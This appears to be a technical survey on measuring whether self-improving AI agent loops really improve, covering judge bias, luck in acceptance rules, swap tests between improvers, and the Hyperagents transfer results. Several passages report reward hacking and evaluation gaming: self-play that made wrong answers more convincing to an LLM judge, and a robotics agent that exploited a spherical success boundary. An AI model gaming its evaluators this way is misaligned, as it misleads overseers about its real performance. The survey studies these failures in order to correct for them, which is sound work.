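Fresh test tasks correct for lucky scores, but they do not correct for a judge that is consistently wrong. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* splits the selection error into random noise and a systematic bias *b*, such as a preference for long or plausible answers. It then considers an audit, meaning an evaluation that plays no part in the loop's choices. The audit's error contains the same bias multiplied by a factor λ. If the rest of the audit's error averages out to zero, then

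$$E[\text{audited gain}] - E[\text{true gain}] = \lambda\,E[b(S_{\text{final}}) - b(s_0)]$$

Here *s*₀ is the initial system, *S*_final is the final one and *E* denotes an average over possible runs. λ is 0 if the auditor's errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, and 1 if the auditor is the same judge used in the same way. Suppose the rewrites only make an agent's reports more persuasive, which raises the judge's bias in its favour by 0.20. An audit with a λ of 0.5 would show a gain of 0.10 when there was none, and using more tasks would not reduce this error. The error can also grow with the number of accepted changes. If λ is not negative, and if each accepted change raises the bias by at least δ and no other change lowers it, then the audit overstates the gain by at least λδ times the number of accepted changes.

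*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), by Chenyu Zhou, measured a large bias of this kind. Zhou trained a small language model by self-play on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with rewards from a judge that had no reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while the share of correct answers fell from 0.209 to 0.202. An audit by the same judge would have reported a gain of 22 percentage points.

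The model's errors had become more convincing. On a sample of 128 problems, the original judge accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers before the first round of self-play and 89 per cent after it, though the number of wrong answers barely changed. For a larger model, the rate rose from 44 to 93 per cent. A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches with the correct answer. In that run, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the judge's scores did not inflate, so the judge's reward probably caused the inflation.

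This experiment changed the model's parameters instead of its harness, but the formula does not depend on what a loop edits. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, as did a strict panel of three judges, so auditing with a different company's model does not guarantee a λ near zero. To estimate λ, evaluators need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as an executable test, a fixed set of labelled examples or an expert panel whose agreement they have measured. Many research tasks with a numerical metric have such a reference, at least for what the metric covers, but there is often none for the quality of a written argument.

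An evaluator written in ordinary code can also make systematic errors. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes a robotics loop by Jiaming Wang that accepted a new skill only after it passed replays, paired trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. The target task never succeeded in 123 rounds. The evaluator for reaching movements used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on its surface. New scenes would not expose this if the evaluator used the same boundary there. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every skill change the loop accepted, so the loop did not produce those acceptances alone.

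### Judges that change during a run

If a loop can edit its own judge, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale. Scores may then rise only because the judge has become more lenient.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets judges improve but restricts when they can change. The system divides a run into epochs, and one judge grades the task agents throughout each epoch. Meanwhile, the system develops rival judges and scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted answers. The anchor consists of human grades for proofs and past accept-or-reject decisions for scientific papers. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current judge only if it does better on the anchor. After a replacement, the system erases every record that depended on the old judge and rescores earlier agents when the search returns to them.

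The comparison on the anchor also accounts for small samples. It ranks judges by a cautious estimate of their success rate, which the true rate should exceed with about 95 per cent probability. A judge that is right on 3 out of 3 examples gets about 0.47, while one that is right on 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73.

The anchor makes successive judges comparable, but not the proofs and papers they grade, because these have no trusted answers. In one test, three graders scored proofs by the system's best prover and by a human-engineered pipeline. The prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 and the pipeline 4.07, but one of the graders came from the system itself. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. The standard errors in the full comparison were about 0.4, so even with all three graders, the apparent lead was weak evidence that the prover was better.

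The results for paper writing depend less on the system's own judge. Four reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of papers by the best writer, against 21.8 per cent for a writer from a search with fixed judges. Without the reviewer that the system had developed, the acceptance rate still rises from 26 to 44 per cent. However, all the reviewers are language models and may share a bias. The reviewer from the fixed-judge search accepted machine-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones.

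Iacob and colleagues countered this bias by collecting machine-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted human- and machine-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80 per cent of the past decisions. Its raw accuracy was lower than the more lenient reviewer's.

The coding results are better evidence, because executable tests decide whether a patch works. The search that was also guided by an evolving code reviewer produced an agent that solved 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark. The agent from the search with fixed evaluation solved 75.0 per cent.

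### Measuring and limiting luck

A null control estimates the spurious gain directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that cannot help, so that any measured gain comes from selection. Unlike the calculation above, it includes the effects of shared tasks and of proposals without a score. For AIDE², a full null run would probably cost about as much as a real one, since grading is the main expense. Grading AIDE₀ 20 times would supply the missing standard deviation with about a fifth of the evaluations in a full run.

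*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) goes further with an acceptance rule called REUSE. It lets a loop reuse one test set and still guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95 per cent, that every accepted change in the run is a real improvement on the tasks the test set represents. The rule accounts for three causes of false acceptances: choosing the best of several candidates, testing over many rounds, and proposals that adapt to earlier results on the same data.

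REUSE first restricts what the improver learns from the test set. The improver sees only the decision to accept or reject, not the test scores or logs. It can study separate development data without limit.

For tests that a system either passes or fails, the rule then looks at the tasks on which exactly one of the two systems succeeds. If the candidate wins 15 out of 20 such tasks, the rule asks how often a fair coin would land heads at least 15 times in 20 tosses. The answer is about 2 per cent. This would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold for a single comparison, but REUSE sets a much stricter one. In round *t*, after *p* earlier acceptances and with *K* candidates per round, each comparison gets an error allowance of

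$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

where α is the error allowed for the whole run. The binomial coefficient and *K*ᵖ together count the sequences of decisions that could have led to this point. Since the improver learns nothing else from the test set, each sequence fixes which candidates come next without further reference to the test data. Every comparison is then an ordinary statistical test, and REUSE only has to divide the error allowance among all of them.

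The error allowance shrinks quickly. AIDE² accepted its seventh rewrite at step 85. With one candidate per round and an α of 5 per cent, REUSE would allow that comparison a chance of error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Part of this allowance also goes towards a lower bound on the size of the improvement. If half is left for the coin-toss test, a pass/fail version of AIDE² would have needed at least 53 tasks on which the two agents differed, and with exactly 53 the rewrite would have had to win them all. A loop with a few dozen tasks could not meet this standard.

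Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a classification problem with plenty of data, predicting forest types from tabular measurements. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a machine-learning pipeline in each of 200 rounds. The researchers then checked every accepted change on 50,000 examples that no method had used. The table gives results for a test set of 2,000 examples over 30 runs.

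| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances, all runs | True gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score in the round, if above the incumbent | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Population search that keeps an elite | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Parent selection as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 |
| Error allowance split evenly over all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
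| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The elite search had the highest rate of false acceptances, at 20.7 per cent. REUSE had none, and it avoided the large loss of progress that came with splitting the error allowance evenly. The simplest rule made 75 false acceptances but ended with the same true gain as REUSE. In this experiment, false acceptances distorted the count of improvements more than they harmed the final product. The test set overstated the simplest rule's final gain by only 0.43 points out of about seven.

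Benchmarks for research agents usually have far fewer tasks, so the overstatement could be much larger. Sun and colleagues leave such agents to future work. Their restriction on feedback would also require a separate set of diagnostic tasks in loops such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose o1 model reads logs and private tests from the tasks that produce the score.

### Accepting changes without scores

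A loop can avoid keeping changes that scored well by luck if it doesn't use task scores. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that decides which changes to keep by inspecting the code.

In each generation, ELITE identifies several limitations of the current agent and writes a separate modified version to address each one. Scripts discard versions that do not compile, lack a required interface or edit files outside the permitted scope. A language model then looks for changes in the remaining versions that work together, overlap or conflict, and combines a compatible selection of these changes into one new agent. The new agent replaces the old one if it passes stricter checks, which include short trials of the tool calls and the main program but no benchmark tasks.

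On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, the success rate of ELITE's agent rose from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 per cent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3. The three results differ by fewer than two tasks, too few to rank the systems. ELITE finished its run 8.8 times faster than the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times faster than the Huxley-Gödel Machine. ELITE did not use task scores to make choices during the run, so the winner's curse cannot explain the gain unless the researchers picked the reported agent by its score.

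The method avoids errors in scoring but can introduce errors in the language model's judgement of code. The checks are important, because performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the script-based filter, but passing them only shows that the program runs. A change can run, look sensible and still have no effect. For example, the penalty in AIDE₈₅ never altered which solution the agent submitted, yet a language model inspecting the code might well have kept it.

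## How to test whether the improving procedure got better

Fresh test tasks and strict acceptance rules can show that a loop has produced a better agent, but not that its improver has become better at producing them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls self-improvement recursive when a change the system keeps affects how it produces the next improvement. A rewritten improver meets this condition even if it is worse than the old one, so evaluators need to measure the improver separately from the system it works on.

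### Two reasons for a larger gain

How much an improver achieves depends on what it starts from. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* therefore treats the gain as a function of both. Let *s* be the system at the start, leaving out its improver, and let *I* be the improver. The expected audited gain is

$$g(s,I)=E[a(s')-a(s)]$$

Here *s′* is the system that *I* produces from *s* with a fixed budget, *a* is the audit score, and *E* is the average over possible runs. The budget's size matters because an improver that leads after 20 proposals may trail after 50.

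The improver gain on *s* compares a later improver, *I*₁, with an earlier one, *I*₀:

$$g(s,I_1)-g(s,I_0)$$

If the earlier improver raises a system's score by 0.04 on average and the later one raises it by 0.06, the improver gain on that system is 0.02.

An ordinary run doesn't provide these two numbers. The earlier improver works on the earlier system and the later improver works on the later system, so both arguments of *g* have changed. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* gives an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 on average when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B. A might be an agent that lacks most of the skills it needs, while B is a capable agent that writes its answers in the wrong format.

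If the earlier improver works on A and the later one on B, the gain per round rises by 0.7, although the two improvers are equally good. Checking that both systems had the same score beforehand wouldn't reveal the problem, since both scored zero. The difference splits into two parts:

$$g(B,I_1)-g(A,I_0)=\big[g(B,I_1)-g(B,I_0)\big]+\big[g(B,I_0)-g(A,I_0)\big]$$

The first bracket, the improver gain on B, is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The second, the effect of starting from B instead of A, is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Both brackets contain *g*(B, *I*₀), which the run never measured. It is the gain that the earlier improver would have made from the later system.

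An improver may be getting better even when each round adds less to the system's score, because gains tend to shrink as the system approaches the highest score it can reach.

### Why more runs of the same kind don't help

The possible pairings of systems and improvers form a grid, with a row for each system, a column for each improver, and each system's own improver on the diagonal. A self-modifying run covers only the diagonal. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calls this the diagonal problem and proves that no amount of data from the diagonal can reveal the improver gain.

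The proof compares two possible worlds. In both, each system *s* comes with exactly one improver, φ(*s*). Improvers differ in quality in the first world. In the second, any improver working on *s* produces the same distribution of results as φ(*s*) does in the first. Every run pairs systems with their own improvers, so the two worlds produce the same data, however many runs there are and wherever they start. The improver gain is always zero in the second world but can be anything in the first, so we can't determine it from the data.

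The proof holds only if the system fully determines its improver. If random changes sometimes give the same system different improvers, some comparisons in a set of runs are informative. Such differences are unlikely in loops that change their improver only through their own accepted edits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the agent that does the tasks also makes the next edit to itself.

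### The swap test

The missing information has to come from pairing an improver with a system that isn't its own. A swap test does this as follows.

1. Save one version of the task agent, including its code, prompts and memory, and make identical copies.
2. Give some copies to the earlier improver and some to the later one, with the same budget for each.
3. Run each improver several times, because the results vary by chance.
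4. Audit all the resulting systems on held-out tasks, with a grader that doesn't share the biases of the loop's own judge.
5. Subtract the earlier improver's average score from the later improver's.

The final scores are enough, because both improvers start from the same system and its score cancels out:

$$g(s,I_1)-g(s,I_0)=E[a(s'_1)]-E[a(s'_0)]$$

Here *s′*₁ and *s′*₀ are the systems that the later and earlier improvers produce.

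In a two-by-two design, evaluators start this test from each of two systems, usually an early and a late one from the same run. The table shows hypothetical gains for this design.

| | Earlier improver | Later improver | Improver gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Later system | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The improver got better on both systems, but the later system was harder to improve. An ordinary run would show only the gains of 0.10 and 0.09, so the improver would seem to have got slightly worse.

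The table also shows that the improver's share of a change can depend on which system is used to compare the improvers. On the later system, the observed change of −0.01 splits into 0.05 from the improver and −0.06 from the system. On the earlier system, it splits into 0.02 and −0.03. The later improver has a larger advantage on the later system, perhaps because it has adapted to that system's code. Evaluators should decide in advance whether to measure the improver gain on one system or average it over a stated set of systems.

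The starting copies must be identical except for the improver. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* rejects a comparison in a system called SwarmRSI because the later arm inherited pieces of earlier solutions. It also rejects the Hyperagents transfer experiment because the task agent was moved along with the improver.

Evaluators who compare improvers on equal budgets should also state which resource they matched. Two improvers that each make 50 proposals may use very different numbers of tokens or amounts of computing time.

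A swap is harder when one program is both the task agent and the improver. The Darwin Gödel Machine still allows it, because one agent can edit a copy of another agent's code. Its frozen-improver experiment already relies on this.

### An evolving improver against a frozen one

In that experiment, the version in which the initial agent made every modification levelled off, while the full loop kept improving. This is evidence that letting the modifier change helped over that run. It does not isolate the improver gain, because the two loops soon held different agents. The initial agent might have improved the full loop's agents just as much if it had worked on them.

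The researchers could test this by having the initial agent and a late agent each modify the same set of agents, drawn from both archives. Even then, the test would mostly measure how well each agent carries out a change, since o1 decides what to change in this system.

### The success of an agent's descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents by what their descendants achieve. In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, define the clade metaproductivity of an agent *a* as the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. If the search picks its final agent by true performance, this is

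$$\mathrm{CMP}(a)=E\left[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\right]$$

where *C*(*a*) is the final clade and *U*(*a′*) is the share of tasks that agent *a′* solves.

The search can't observe this value in advance, so it uses the share of tests the clade has passed so far as an estimate. Suppose an agent has passed 4 of 10 tests, and its two children have passed 6 of 10 and 8 of 10. The estimate for the agent is 18 out of 30, or 0.6, although its own score is 0.4. The search tends to expand agents with high estimates, but it chooses partly at random so that it also expands some agents whose clades have had fewer tests.

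Wang and colleagues compared this estimate with the scores that guide two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the self-improving coding agent of Robeyns and colleagues. The pooled estimate had a correlation with long-run success of 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. The scores based on an agent's own performance had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44, so even the highest accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in long-run success.

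The pooled estimate has an advantage in this comparison because it includes descendants' results. The weak correlations for the other guides are still evidence against the assumption that the best coders are also the best agents to build on.

Clade metaproductivity is a sensible guide for a search, but it doesn't measure the improver gain. An agent belongs to its own clade, so a high-scoring agent has high clade metaproductivity even if none of its descendants improves on it. For example, suppose one agent scores 0.50 and its best descendant scores 0.52, while another scores 0.30 and its best descendant scores 0.50. The first agent has higher clade metaproductivity, although the improvement in the second agent's clade is ten times as large.

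Each agent in this search edits its own code, so a productive clade may have begun with a skilled editor or with code that was easy to improve. Measuring the rise in score instead of the final score would not distinguish between the two. A swap test would hold the starting code constant by giving both agents the same third agent to edit.

### A better final product

We can learn even less about the improver from the final product. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change its training data, its harness and its base model's parameters. A scheduler chooses which of these to work on next. After each complete improvement run, called a term, a meta-level agent revises the scheduler's policy. The base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fills all of these roles, so the system gets no help from a stronger model.

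In the first term, the system's average score on four benchmarks rose by 10.9 points. A fixed order chosen by people, with the same three kinds of change and the same budget, gained 7.3 points, so the comparison favours adaptive scheduling. But the meta-level agent starts work only after a term ends, so its revisions cannot have contributed to the 10.9 points. Tan and colleagues needed another experiment to find out whether those revisions helped.

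### Swap tests with positive and mixed results

The experiment used two copies of the system released after the first term. The original improver worked on one copy, and the improver that the meta-level agent had revised worked on the other. Both improvers had the same budget, and both copies were scored on the same sealed tests. The revised improver added 7.2 points on average and the original added 4.9, so the improver gain was 2.3 points.

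The revised improver did better on all four benchmarks, so a fluke on one benchmark is unlikely to explain its advantage. It led by 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and by 1.7 on SWE-bench Pro. It led by 2.6 on a set of hard science questions and by 3.3 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

This is direct evidence of a better improver, but only in a narrow case. The meta-level agent had just studied a full term on the same benchmarks, so its revisions may be partly specific to them. Tan and colleagues average over five runs with different random seeds but do not report how much the advantage varied across runs. They also count the meta-level agent's budget separately, so the equal budgets in the test do not include the resources used to revise the improver.

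An older swap test, on the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP; Zelikman et al., 2024), had mixed results. STOP's improver rewrites programs, including itself. The researchers gave the improver from each iteration the same held-out tasks and initial solutions. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* reports that the self-improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The improver gain therefore depends on the base model as well as the improver's code, so a result with one model is weak evidence about another.

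*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* lists five other studies that compare earlier and later versions of an improver from the same starting point, and all five report that the later version did better. Sivia learns to draw, and MASS uses one model as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Ishibashi and colleagues (2025) work with a model that invents algorithms for improving models. *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (2026) and RSIFlow improve agent systems.

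| Study | Improvers compared | Shared start | Equal budget stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivia | initial and learned updater | the same skill and findings | yes |
| MASS | model before and after one generation | the same tasks | yes |
| Ishibashi and colleagues | generators from iterations 1 to 3 | one seed model | no |
| *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* | original and updated improver | one released system | no |
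| RSIFlow | improvers from rounds 0 to 4 | one initial task agent | no |

The last three are weaker evidence, because a later improver may have scored higher by using more resources. MASS matched its budgets, but language models judged the outputs, and one of the two external judges was a model that also wrote its synthetic tasks. Its scores on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat, so the judges may have rewarded something other than better work. Sivia's drawings have no executable test, so its result depends on how reliable the grading is.

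CollabFlow, Frontis-MA1 and Turbo Harness also have same-start comparisons. The Frontis-MA1 paper describes the system as a step towards recursive self-improvement that does not yet achieve it.

### The ignition test of AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test on a research agent. They reason that self-improvement can turn diminishing returns into accelerating ones only if a discovered agent is a better improver than the agent that discovered it. They call the comparison between these two agents an ignition test.

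Both arms began with AIDE₄₇ as the inner agent. AIDE₄₇ was the incumbent after the first 50 steps of the main run. In one arm, AIDE₄₇ also ran the outer loop and rewrote copies of itself. In the other, AIDE_human ran the outer loop, as it had in the main run. Each arm had three independent runs of 50 steps.

The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in the outer loop and 0.782 with AIDE_human. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, but they conclude that AIDE₄₇ shows no obvious loss of ability in the outer loop compared with AIDE_human.

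The average for AIDE₄₇ came close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE_human. Because each arm had only three runs, the researchers do not claim that AIDE₄₇ is faster. A 20-step budget might have favoured AIDE₄₇, but choosing that budget after seeing the curves would be another way of picking a lucky score. A new test could set the budget at 20 steps before the runs begin.

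Both final grades are selection scores, not audits, so luck inflates them, possibly by different amounts. Suppose no rewrite is really better, but all 50 of one improver's proposals run, while half of the other's crash and get no grade. The first improver has more chances of a lucky score. If grades of the same agent vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, the first improver's final grade would be about 0.003 higher on average, which is more than the difference between the two arms.

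The test also doesn't compare AIDE₄₇ with AIDE₀, the version it descends from. Even a clear win over AIDE_human would not show that the accepted rewrites had made AIDE₄₇ a better improver, because AIDE₀ might have beaten AIDE_human too. Running AIDE₀ and AIDE₄₇ in the outer loop from the same start would test directly whether the rewrites helped.

### What a decisive ignition test would cost

The number of runs needed depends on how much final grades vary between runs of the same improver. Srikanth and colleagues do not report the standard deviation, so the following calculation assumes it is 0.01. It also assumes that runs are independent, final grades are roughly normally distributed, and both arms vary equally.

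Under these assumptions, three runs per arm give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±0.023 around the observed difference, so AIDE₄₇ could be anywhere from 0.025 worse to 0.021 better than AIDE_human. The incumbent's grade rose by only 0.075 in the entire main run, so the test could have missed a substantial difference in either direction.

A common standard for a decisive test is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference, the number of runs per arm is

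$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, for a two-sided significance level of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent. The table gives *n* for several values of σ and δ. The smallest entries should be slightly higher, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of σ.

| True difference | σ = 0.005 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
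|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 4 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.005 | 16 | 63 | 252 |
| 0.002 | 99 | 393 | 1,570 |

With a standard deviation of 0.01, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes 16 runs per arm, or 32 in total. The main run produced 100 agents in eight days, so a run of 50 steps would take about four days. The 32 runs would take about 128 days one after another, or about four days in parallel with enough computing power. Either way, the system would have to evaluate 1,600 proposals, compared with 300 in the actual test.

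A proper swap test would also audit every final agent. Srikanth and colleagues' protocol for held-out benchmarks allows spending up to $500 per agent on ALE-Bench, $330 on MLE-Bench and $45 on weather forecasting. For 32 agents, that is at most $28,000, not counting FML-Bench, which caps steps instead of dollars. The audits would also add noise. If this noise also had a standard deviation of 0.01, the variance would double, and so would the number of runs needed.

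A cheaper design would ask each improver for many single proposals, each starting from the same agent, and compare the average grades. One proposal needs one evaluation instead of 50, so the same money would pay for many more comparisons. But this measures only the gain from a single proposal. An improver that learns from its failed attempts might do no better than another on the first proposal but much better by the fiftieth.

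### From one better improver to compounding

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* defines compounding as improver gains that grow over time, which is a stronger claim than an improver gain alone. Suppose four successive improvers start from the same system and gain 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07. The improver gain is 0.01 each time, so it is not growing. If they gained 0.04, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.11 instead, the improver gains would be 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, which would fit the definition.

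To support the claim, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over a number of generations stated in advance. The starting systems would need enough room for improvement, because otherwise even a much better improver could add little. Researchers would also have to report all the resources used, including human work and the resources used on failed proposals, since later improvers might produce larger gains only by using more resources. RSIFlow comes close in one respect, because it tries the improvers from five rounds on the same initial agent, but it does not state that their budgets were equal.

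Tan and colleagues followed their two versions of MetaRSI for five terms. The version with meta-level revisions gained 26.2 points and the version without them gained 20.7. The gap widened every term. But only the second term was a swap test, and it accounts for 2.3 points of the final 5.5-point gap. From the third term on, the two improvers were working on different systems, so the other 3.2 points may partly reflect the systems they started from.

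Researchers should also decide before the run whether to measure the revised improver's advantage as a difference or a ratio, because one can grow while the other shrinks. In the second term, the revised improver gained 7.2 points against 4.9, and in the fifth it gained 1.4 against 0.7. The difference fell from 2.3 points to 0.7, while the ratio rose from about 1.5 to 2.

Gains can also add up without compounding. Tan and colleagues had six frontier models improve their own harnesses for three terms, and all six gained in every term, by an average of 7.3, 2.8 and then 1.2 points. By the stricter definition, this is accumulation rather than the compounding the researchers describe, because no swap test compared the improvers and each term added less than the one before. For the two models with the lowest initial scores, the second-term gain was 43 and 63 per cent of the first, compared with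 26 to 39 per cent for the other four. This suggests that the room left for improvement strongly affected the gains.

Growth in improver gains is also harder to detect than a single improver gain. The smallest possible test has three successive improvers and asks whether the second gain is larger than the first:

$$\big[g(s,I_2)-g(s,I_1)\big]-\big[g(s,I_1)-g(s,I_0)\big]=g(s,I_2)-2g(s,I_1)+g(s,I_0)$$

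With *n* runs per improver, the variance of this estimate is 6σ²/*n*, compared with 2σ²/*n* for one swap test. Under the assumptions of the ignition example, detecting growth of 0.01 would take 48 runs for each of the three improvers. That is 144 runs and 7,200 proposals to evaluate, all from a single starting system.

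## A test case: moving an improver to a new domain

MetaRSI's revised improver won its swap test on benchmarks that the meta-level agent had just studied. A harder test is to give an improver a kind of task it has never worked on. The most direct published test of this is in *Hyperagents*, where Zhang and colleagues developed improvers on paper review and robot training, then moved them to grading Olympiad mathematics.

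### Results in the original domains

The researchers ran each method five times, with 100 iterations per run, and each run included both paper review and robot rewards. The paper-review score is the share of 100 held-out papers for which the agent correctly predicts acceptance or rejection. For the robot, agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and in the held-out test they had to write a reward that makes the robot raise its torso as high as possible. The table gives median test scores with 95 per cent intervals.

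| | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Improver frozen in its initial form | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive: each new agent replaces its parent | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with hand-customised instructions | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

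The full system beat the frozen improver in both domains, so letting the improver change helped over a whole run. The comparison does not isolate the improver's effect, and neither did the Darwin Gödel Machine's version of this experiment. The full system's lead over the customised Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. On coding, hyperagents rose from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain similar to the original Darwin Gödel Machine's.

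The zeros for paper review exaggerate the differences. The initial agent scored zero because its answers had the wrong format. In one run, a later version accepted 99 per cent of papers and judged 49 per cent of them correctly, so an agent can score about 0.5 with valid answers and almost no judgement. Roughly 0.2 of the full system's 0.710 therefore reflects better reviewing. The frozen improver mostly failed to produce valid answers, since even the top of its interval, 0.130, is far below the score from accepting every paper. A human-written reviewer prompt for an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, scored 0.630.

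The fault in the paper-review format could also hide progress on robot rewards until a rewrite fixed the format. An agent that got none of its first ten papers right did not go on to the full set of training tasks in either domain, and the loop gave it zero for the tasks it had not attempted.

The robot results depend less on format, although many of the initial agent's reward functions did not compile. Rewarding height directly makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. The full system's agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the customised Darwin Gödel Machine's agents often wrote rewards that only made it stand. The two systems' agents therefore differed in how they designed rewards, but this difference raised the median score by only 0.024.

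### The imp@k measure

To compare improvers directly, Zhang and colleagues define improvement at *k*, or imp@*k*. An improver *M* starts from a task agent *A* and produces up to *k* new agents from *A* and its descendants. *M* itself stays fixed throughout. If *Â* is the new agent with the highest validation score, then

$$\mathrm{imp@}k(M,A)=\mathrm{test}(\hat A)-\mathrm{test}(A)$$

Choosing the agent on validation tasks and scoring it on test tasks avoids the winner's curse. If two improvers start from the same *A*, the difference between their average imp@*k* values is the improver gain. The researchers set *k* to 50. They acknowledge that a rise from 0.0 to 0.1 counts the same in this measure as a rise from 0.7 to 0.8, although the second is usually harder to achieve.

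They also needed a rule for choosing which improver to move from each earlier run. They gave every agent *i* in the archive a growth score based on how much its descendants improved on it:

$$G(i)=\frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j\in D(i)}(\alpha_j-\alpha_i)\,0.6^{\,d(i,j)}$$

Here *D*(*i*) is the set of agent *i*'s descendants, α is an agent's score and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the number of generations between *i* and *j*. Suppose an agent scores 0.40, its two children score 0.50 and 0.40, and a grandchild scores 0.60. The first agent's growth score is (0.10 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.36) / 3, or 0.044. The researchers moved the agent with the highest growth score among those with at least three descendants.

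The rule uses only scores from the original domains, so it cannot favour improvers that happen to suit mathematics grading. But it can favour agents with an obvious fault, because fixing that fault once raises the scores of all their descendants. A high growth score is therefore weak evidence of a skilled improver until the improver has worked on something else.

### From paper review and robots to mathematics grading

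In the new domain, the task agent receives an Olympiad problem, a candidate solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines. It must choose one of four grades: incorrect, partial, almost or correct. The score is the share of grades that match those of human experts.

The initial improver and the improvers from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine both had a median imp@50 of 0.0, with the top of the latter's interval at 0.010. The transferred hyperagents reached 0.630, with an interval from 0.540 to 0.630. All three groups started from task agents with a median score of zero.

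The comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine isolates the improver's effect less well than the comparison with the initial improver. The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop has a fixed, hand-written instruction step that the hyperagent loop lacks, so the two groups of transferred agents differed in more than their improvers. The researchers also ran the initial improver in the hyperagent loop, and its median was again 0.0.

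The Decoder reported these results in March 2026 in *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*. In October, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* objected that each transferred hyperagent kept its old task agent, which may have been easier to improve than the initial one even though both scored zero. For example, the best paper-review agent had gained error handling and separate instructions for each domain. An improver might only need to add instructions for mathematics to an agent like that, whereas the initial agent would need more work.

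### Moving the improver without the task agent

The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026 separates the task agent from the improver. Zhang and colleagues removed either the task agent changes or the improver changes from the history of code changes behind each transferred hyperagent. They then ran 50 iterations on mathematics grading, resetting the improver to its starting form before every modification. The table gives imp@50 for each run, with means calculated from those values.

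| Transferred part | Five runs, lowest to highest | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.028 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.170 |
| Improver only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.606 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.606 |

The four rows form a two-by-two design, which lets us calculate the improver gain from two starting points. The gain is about 0.58 (0.606 − 0.028) with the initial task agent and about 0.44 (0.606 − 0.170) with the transferred task agents. The later improvers were better from both starting points, which answers the main objection to the original experiment.

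Five runs per group are enough to see an effect this large. Every run with only the improver transferred beat every run with neither part transferred. If the transfer made no difference, the two groups would separate this completely, in either direction, only once in 126 times. Each transferred improver came from a separate earlier run, so the result does not depend on one lucky improver.

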